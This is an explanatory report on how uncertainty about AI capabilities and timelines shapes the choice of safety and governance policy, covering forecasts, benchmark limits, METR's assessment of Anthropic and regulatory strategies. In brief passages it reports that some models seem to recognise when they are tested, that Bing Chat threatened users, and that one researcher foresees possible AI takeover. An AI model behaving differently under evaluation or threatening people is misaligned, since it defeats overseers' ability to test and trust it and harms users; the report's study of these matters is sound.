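# How uncertainty about AI capabilities affects the choice of safety, ethics and governance policy

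## What is uncertain about AI capabilities, and how far do experts disagree?

AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how widely people use them or what effects that use has. Legislators, companies and research funders have to act on beliefs about these capabilities, but informed people disagree widely about them. In November 2026 one group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. The median expert on a panel polled that spring expected AI to outperform strong professionals at desk work around 2050, if it does so this century at all.

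Beliefs about AI capabilities matter because safety, ethics and governance work depends on them. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring their dangers. Ethics work is research and practice on fairness, rights, labour, accountability and moral status as they relate to AI. Governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. All of this work takes time. Governments have to draft a law and then set up an inspectorate, and a research field relies on people who may not have finished their degrees. Someone who expects the critical systems next year will therefore want different things done from someone who expects them in 2050.

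In AI forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though almost every forecaster sets the threshold differently. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when either will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over many years rather than a single date.

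### Three stages and two unknowns

Discussions of when AI will "arrive" tend to treat separate events as one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, distinguishes capability, when a system first shows an ability, perhaps only in a laboratory; deployment, when firms and public bodies put it to use; and societal transformation, which happens as that use accumulates. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process into four stages. These are the invention of new methods, the development of products from them, the decision of a person or firm to adopt a product, and the slow spread of adoption through an economy. The stages can be decades apart. Electric dynamos were in wide use for nearly 40 years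 before they showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned the whole factory around electricity.

It is uncertain both what present AI systems can do and what later ones will be able to do. People argue mostly about later systems, but finding out what present systems can do is surprisingly hard, even though they can be tested directly.

As of December 2026, what AI systems can do on some specific tasks is much clearer than what those results imply about their general ability. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. In *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace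 problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the problem, a question about operators that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

### Why present ability is hard to read

Evaluators usually measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies, appear in the text used to train a model, in which case a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. The RAND study lists remedies that include question sets that change every month, tests that a program generates on the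 spot, and question sets kept under strict access controls. All of them cost money and need constant upkeep.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to get round the ceiling with a measure that has no maximum score. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of human expert effort, that a model completes at a given success rate. The record has risen quickly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey in April and May that asked panellists to predict the longest horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching the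 median forecast for the end of the year.

It is also unclear what a given horizon means. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had used METR's measure to predict when AI would replace human programmers at a leading company. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group had looked for an alternative because nobody knows what horizon AI would need to do this, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upward as the computing power and efficiency behind the models grow, and this choice alone leads to vastly different dates from the same data.

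The tasks that are easiest to score are rarely the ones that matter most. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam tests the recall and application of memorised law, which language models do very well. It has little to do with preparing a legal filing, which has no single correct answer and over which good lawyers differ on strategy. Their most instructive example is an older, simpler AI tool that Epic, a hospital software company, built to predict sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the test records contained a clue that is missing from the records of patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

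One of their examples, written in 2025, was that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. Projects like Sumner's now make that hard to maintain, but the general point, that a test measures only what someone found a way to score, does not depend on the example.

AI systems' skills are also uneven, so a single scale from ordinary to exceptional ability fits them less well than it fits people. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes one such scale. It starts at "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg places "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. Yet AI systems have already settled famous mathematical problems, while Legg still treats minimal AGI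 as something yet to come.

Much of the best evidence is private. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Even people who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. Evaluators also worry that some models seem to recognise when they are being tested.

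### What the disagreement turns on

Disputes about the future of AI are largely about the questions that Sarma and colleagues call cruxes: whether present methods will be enough, how fast AI use will spread, and whether AI that does AI research will make progress self-reinforcing.

Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and then improve by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Many researchers have doubted that scaling up this approach will lead to AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The reasons given were diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. François Chollet, who created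 a well-known test of abstract reasoning, has argued that the industry's fixation on language models delayed AGI by five to ten years. On this view, a system can keep improving at whatever its developers can train it on and still lack a basic ability, such as learning an unfamiliar job as a new employee does.

Evidence since then has mostly contradicted the doubters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) finds that the drivers of progress he identified in March 2025, including larger initial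 training and more computation when answering, have all kept working so far.

Still, the interpretation of these answers depends a good deal on what counts as a "current approach". A respondent who thought in early 2025 that bigger language models alone would fall short may have been right, and progress may still have been fast because developers changed their methods. The AAAI question, as Voss reports it, also didn't specify a date, so doubt about current methods is only weak evidence about timing.

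The sceptics have a stronger case about how slowly AI use spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also examined about 50 uses of prediction in consequential decisions about individuals, such as those on criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, much of what they know is not written down, and regulators often require caution. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to beat any human at chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a broadly similar process, because developers cannot let cars learn by crashing many times. The usage figures are now old, but the argument does not depend on them, and Narayanan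 and Kapoor maintain that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

It is uncertain whether AI always needs wide adoption to have large effects. An AI company that uses its own models for its research is both their developer and their first user. It can adopt them without having to retrain hospital staff, for example, and has few regulators to satisfy. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree most sharply on this point, although the two sides have since published a list of things on which they agree.

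In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or perhaps because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

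In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times attributable to AI alone. Their calculation can be roughly reproduced by taking the excess over the old pace, 0.9, multiplying it by four fifths to get about 0.7, and adding back the original pace. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3, so the estimate depends heavily on which of two defensible readings of the benchmark data is used. The higher number shocked the forecasters. In August they had written that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they estimated a speed-up that had a probability of under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

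They then ran several extrapolations of when AI could replace human researchers altogether. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, but later dates when the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from the same company and some use the METR assessment itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the METR evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. He still thinks the central finding is significant, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would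 stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The forecasts as they stand

The table below lists current forecasts and what each forecaster was predicting. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own distribution in the essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). Legg's latest figure comes from *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). The last two rows are older forecasts from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports answers collected from researchers in 2023.

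| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, if no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
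| Shane Legg, 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI: an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Over 50% before 2028; provisionally 65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, surveyed 20 April to 11 May 2026, published June | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
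| The same survey, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI: powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2023, published 2025 | High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
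| The same survey | Full automation of labour: the same standard, applied to every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The institute also asked for the year in which most of its panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI first exists. The AI Futures figure for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and whether anybody does is a matter of policy.

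Other well-known people have moved towards early dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the DeepMind founder now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the METR assessment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential for AI takeover within six to twelve months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

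### How much of the spread is a matter of definition

Some of the variation in forecasts certainly comes from how the questions are worded. The clearest evidence is a survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents put machines that can do every *task* at 2047 and machines that can do every *occupation* at 2116, 69 years later. The survey told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption, so Sarma and colleagues cannot be right that the gap exists because the later milestone also requires economic deployment. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and the dates should be close. The small change in wording seems to have led respondents to imagine a different future, and neither date deserves much trust to the nearest decade. It also matters which date people repeat, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts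 of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the same data, finds that the task-based date has had far more publicity.

Loose definitions can also make agreement look greater than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster could expect parity in this sense and still think that the economy of 2040 will look much like today's.

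Yet experts still disagree widely when they forecast nearly the same target. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo (of the AI Futures Project), Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil were all asked in what year AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was around 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, even after his estimates had moved earlier, as Ord notes. The gap is starker in the 2026 forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is in most respects a harder target than the institute's AGI, because it has to beat the best experts rather than the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20% for the easier target by 2039. The panel's requirements on cost and commercial availability, and the wait for a majority to agree, might account for a few years of this difference, but they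 can hardly account for all of it.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from when people answered. The panel replied half a year before the METR assessment came out, and panels update slowly. Forecasters also have a short track record. Todd scored various groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason to lean towards a date earlier than the panel's median. It is a weaker reason to accept 2027, because success at predicting the next year and a half of benchmark results does not show that anyone can predict when AI will outdo every expert.

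Experts also disagree in ways that more information has so far not resolved. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ord argues that each person should therefore hold a broad probability distribution, because it would be odd to give almost no weight to the chance that equally competent peers see things more clearly. He adds that the individual forecasts are already broad. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, so quoting only the median leaves out most of his uncertainty.

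Ord wrote before the most striking evidence came in, and someone who held Ord's distribution in the spring should probably have since shifted some probability to the next few years. But evidence from one company, much of it redacted and open to several interpretations, does not justify ruling out the later decades.

Decision researchers use the term *deep uncertainty* when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Experts on AI disagree about both. Their probabilities for the next two years differ several times over, and these rest on rival models. In one, automated research speeds up further research. In the other, hospitals, courts and factories set the pace of change, whatever laboratories achieve. Averaging the forecast dates does little to resolve this disagreement, because the midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which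 is not the year to prepare for under either model.

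## Should governments act now or wait for better evidence?

Governments can regulate AI now, on weak evidence, or wait until they know more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do little good or cause harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may harm people before it acts.

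Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they give several reasons why the dilemma is so difficult for AI. A major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. Some legislators have tied safety duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers then found that they could also make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers, which this kind of threshold does not count. Figures in Bengio and colleagues' report also went out of date quickly. In February 2026, they put the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete at about half an hour of human work, three months before METR's result of just over three hours.

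Waiting does not necessarily produce the missing evidence. Some of it appears only once people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Other evidence stays inside the companies, such as what data they trained on and what went wrong in their tests. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that waits will therefore learn much less than it hopes unless someone is collecting evidence and has to share it.

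### Which mistake costs more?

A common argument for acting now is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare two possible arrival dates for transformative AI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators may respond with hurried and inconsistent rules. If it does not arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for test facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which they can use anyway.

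This comparison is persuasive when preparing means hiring people and building laboratories, but much less so when it means restricting what companies and researchers may do. Sarma and colleagues point out that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than start-ups can, so premature regulation may protect incumbents. Rules may also block uses of AI that defend against attacks, and discourage developers from releasing open models, which would concentrate power in a few laboratories. They will also prevent some research, and although the lost discoveries can't be counted, economists have measured a similar effect in medicine. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

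Excessive caution can also cause deaths. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that heavy regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to compete, and that air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The example undermines the assumption that regulating too little risks catastrophe while regulating too much only wastes money, although how much regulators were to blame is open to dispute.

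Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress tried to control home copying early by requiring makers of digital audio recorders to build in limits on copying and to pay royalties. People soon copied music on personal computers instead, and Winter and Bullock describe the law as mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The mistake did fairly little damage because few people bought the recorders that the law covered. A similar mistake in AI policy could do more harm if legislators believed they had dealt with the problem.

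Both sides find support in the history of the internet. Winter and Bullock think that the US government's hands-off approach to it has aged better than the Recording Act. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw a different lesson from the network's design. Engineers designed its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. As early as 1976, researchers were documenting hundreds of computer crimes and proposing security measures. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. He could not stop it, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and these became effectively locked in as commercial users and providers joined the network.

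These two lessons are compatible. Letting firms experiment with online services worked well, but postponing security did not. Early choices are hard to reverse in both cases, so a government that waits lets engineers and companies make some of them.

Sarma and colleagues warn that the case for preparation can justify almost any additional precaution, because its burden looks small next to a possible catastrophe. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs some estimate of how much a given delay would add to the danger.

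### What a delay costs when preparation takes years

Whether governments should act now or wait depends largely on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Suppose that a dangerous capability has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year, and that preparing for it takes four years. If a government starts today, the chance that the capability arrives before it is ready is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. If the government first waits three years, it will be unready for seven years, and the chance rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)⁷. The delay therefore adds (1 − *p*)⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁷ to the chance of being unready.

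For example, if the capability has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after four years is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. After seven years it is 0.95⁷, or 69.8%. The three-year delay therefore adds 11.6 percentage points (calculated before rounding) to the chance that the capability has already arrived.

| Chance of arrival each year | Unready if work starts now | Unready if work starts in three years | Added by waiting |
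|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 18.5% | 30.2% | 11.6 points |
| 15% | 47.8% | 67.9% | 20.1 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 5.5 points |

Current forecasts span most of this range, although they concern different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or a little under 2% a year. Toby Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI implies 5–6% a year, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% before 2028 implies roughly 30–60% a year.

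Delaying a four-year programme by three years adds the most risk when the capability has a 17% chance of arriving each year. At that point, the delay raises the chance of being unready by about 20 percentage points. When the yearly chance is higher, the delay adds less risk, because the programme will probably finish too late even if it starts today. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's numbers should therefore put much more weight on measures that work quickly. If a measure takes only one year and the capability has a 50% chance of arriving each year, waiting three years raises the chance of being unready from 50% to 94%.

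The calculation leaves out what a government would learn by waiting, which is the main reason to wait. As a rough allowance for this, suppose that preparation prevents some share of the harm if it is in place when the capability arrives, and that a government that waits three years will know enough to prevent a larger share. If the chance of the capability arriving is 1% a year, the extra knowledge has to make preparation at least 3% more effective to justify waiting. At 5% a year the improvement has to be 17%, and at 15% a year it has to be 63%. (The figures come from dividing 1 by (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the annual chance of arrival, and they do not depend on the lead time.) People who expect AI to advance slowly can therefore reasonably wait even if they expect to learn only a little, while people who expect the capability soon would need to believe they would learn a great deal in three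 years.

Even this oversimplifies the choice. The yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant, half-finished preparations are usually worth something, and a government can start now and revise its plans as it learns. Those plans are easier to revise if it has hired evaluators, for example, than if it has passed a detailed statute that a later legislature would have to repeal.

### Learning about harm that cannot be undone

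Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open "option value". Suppose a new technology will yield benefits worth 20 over its lifetime if it is harmless, including 1 in the first year. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case widespread use will cause an irreversible loss of 50. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50, or 13. But if waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 19, or 17.1, because society would give up the first year's benefit but adopt the technology only if it was harmless.

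This result depends on the harm being hard to reverse and on people being able to learn about it before they use the technology widely. If society could withdraw a harmful technology after a year and lose only 3, adopting it immediately would be worth 17.7, and waiting would be a mistake. If people could learn about the harm only through wide use, they would learn nothing from waiting a year, and the delay would lower the expected value to 12.1.

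In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model the adoption of a new technology across many sectors, while society learns about its risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up. Without regulation, firms that do not bear all the damage they cause will not follow that path. In the published version of the paper, a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. This makes sense because a mistake in a hospital or a power grid can do more damage than one in an advertising agency.

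In their model, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster progress increases the benefits lost with each year of delay, but it also increases what society stands to lose if the technology turns out to be harmful, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Under these assumptions, a forecast of fast progress is a reason for more caution in using AI, at least while the risks remain unclear.

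The model applies to only part of the AI debate, because it concerns the adoption of a technology. Slower adoption would not prevent a harm that began inside an AI company, from an AI system that the company used for its own research or that someone stole. It would also do little to reveal harms that appear only in use, unless some people kept using the technology in the meantime.

Economists who recommend waiting usually mean that society should delay the technology until it knows more, but in arguments about regulation, waiting usually means delaying the rules while companies release the technology. Both positions rely on the value of learning before making an irreversible choice, but they differ on which choice is irreversible. A harmful model that anyone can download cannot be recalled, and a bad statute can stay in force for decades. This reasoning supports early limits where deployment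 would be harder to undo than the rule, and delaying the rule where the reverse is true.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 several people argued that governments should regulate AI only on strong evidence. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed requirements on developers of the most expensive models. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They had good reason to be cautious, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe against past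 cases, and a government that commits itself heavily on a bad estimate may find it hard to retreat.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Policymakers already see a biased sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but they have more trouble detecting subtle bias in the words it associates with that group. Unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had launched successfully nine times, which contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth launch.

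Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the risks of smoking and later broke with it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that their article did not disclose, including a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founders' stakes in AI start-ups.

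Undisclosed interests do not show that an article's argument is wrong, though they are a good reason to read it more carefully. The article's history is also selective, because it draws on cases in which the warnings proved correct: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Nuclear energy or the Recording Act would give a different impression. The tobacco case does support the narrower point that waiting for the science to settle can let an industry delay its own regulation, since tobacco companies obscured the evidence and drowned out independent research.

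The California report, which Newsom had requested in the same month as the veto, brought the two sides closer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues still want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode, and governments can learn from simulations, adversarial tests and comparable historical cases. They also recommend policies designed to generate evidence. Bommasani and Casper later joined the writing group of the 2026 international report. They now appear to agree that governments should require more disclosure, and the open question is how much evidence governments should have before they restrict what companies may build or sell.

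### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label helps reduce the uncertainty.

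The paper lists 15 such measures for AI. Governments could set up institutes to study risks. They could also require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess risks internally, let an independent body assess them too, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. The law could protect employees who report violations. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one. California and New York have since passed laws that require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

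Some of these rules would also change what companies are willing to write down. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to record a danger in an email, because an opponent may use it in court. If every developer has to document its risk assessments, keeping no record is no longer the safe choice. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted this idea.

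Casper and colleagues concede that documentation is a burden, but note that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding items on the list. Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen because the information had persuaded elected governments, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products its citizens use.

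Testing and reporting rules may not produce evidence good enough to settle the question. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and tests before release are becoming less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have begun to require evaluations, disclosures and incident reports, but they consider it too early to know how useful these will be. The first edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described some approaches that rely less on agreement about the evidence. One is to decide in advance which precautions will follow from which signs of danger, as capability thresholds do. Another is to make developers provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model. Under that second rule, uncertainty about whether a model was safe would delay its release instead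 of delaying government action.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, offer a middle way between early restriction and waiting. In their essay of April 2026 they propose that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
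- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology of such importance, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build competent institutions, so they cannot afford to start once the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock argue against writing detailed restrictions today because uncertainty is profound, but they also argue against simply waiting because lead times are long. Their argument does not need a precise forecast, since even the expert panel's slow timeline leaves a chance of AGI within ten years that few governments would ignore in another field. Libertarians are more likely to reject the assumption about oversight. Winter and Bullock respond that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

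Much of their programme would make more information about AI available. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency in confidence, and independent auditors would eventually check both. Employees could safely report serious dangers even when no one had broken the law. By contrast, California's new protections for people who disclose catastrophic risks cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing those risks. Governments would also test models themselves, share the results with allies and draw up security standards to help companies protect their models from theft.

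Winter and Bullock's other proposals concern governments' capacity to act. They want agencies to pay staff more and hire faster, and they suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The UK's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they think even the UK institute gets far too little. They would also let agencies update important definitions, which agencies can do much faster than legislatures. For example, SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run.

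Some people oppose blocking state AI laws before a federal rule exists to replace them, because Congress can be slow to act. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, Congress might have taken many years to reverse it or fill the gap, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of those companies objected to the basic idea. The email would have had to include the results of safety evaluations, which cost far more than the email, but leading developers run such evaluations anyway. Winter and Bullock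 admit that audits are more burdensome than reports and that whistleblower laws may lead to some frivolous lawsuits. Their claim is plausible for a few large companies but less certain for smaller developers. It holds for security partly because the proposed standards are voluntary. Protecting a model from a determined foreign intelligence service would be expensive, and companies that chose not to pay for it would remain exposed.

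The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it, since even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would be worth many times what they put in. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify nearly anything. Winter and Bullock also treat money as the main constraint, although expert staff and legislators' attention are scarcer. For example, an evaluator who joins a government agency may be leaving a safety research team.

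#### Objections and replies

Some critics see the strategy as convenient for the industry. It postpones every rule that would cost companies much, and Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves suggested expanding government evaluations. But Winter and Bullock do not trust companies to regulate themselves. They write that for-profit firms put shareholders first, and that an industry group cannot force a company that defects to follow its standards. Bullock (2026) adds that people who want strict regulation may find the strategy insufficient but should still prefer it to the status quo. The strategy's measures also overlap heavily with those of Casper and colleagues, whom few would accuse of favouring the industry. The objection still has some force because the strategy does not say what evidence would oblige a government to act, so companies can keep asking for more study.

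Libertarians fear that a government with the power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this danger and are especially concerned about emergency powers, which they think the US Department of War misused to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their programme and rely on oversight by elected officials. They also argue that being good at testing models gives an agency little ability to oppress anyone. This argument is reasonable for testing and reporting, but it is weaker for broad authority to redefine which companies a law covers, and they accept that such authority has democratic drawbacks.

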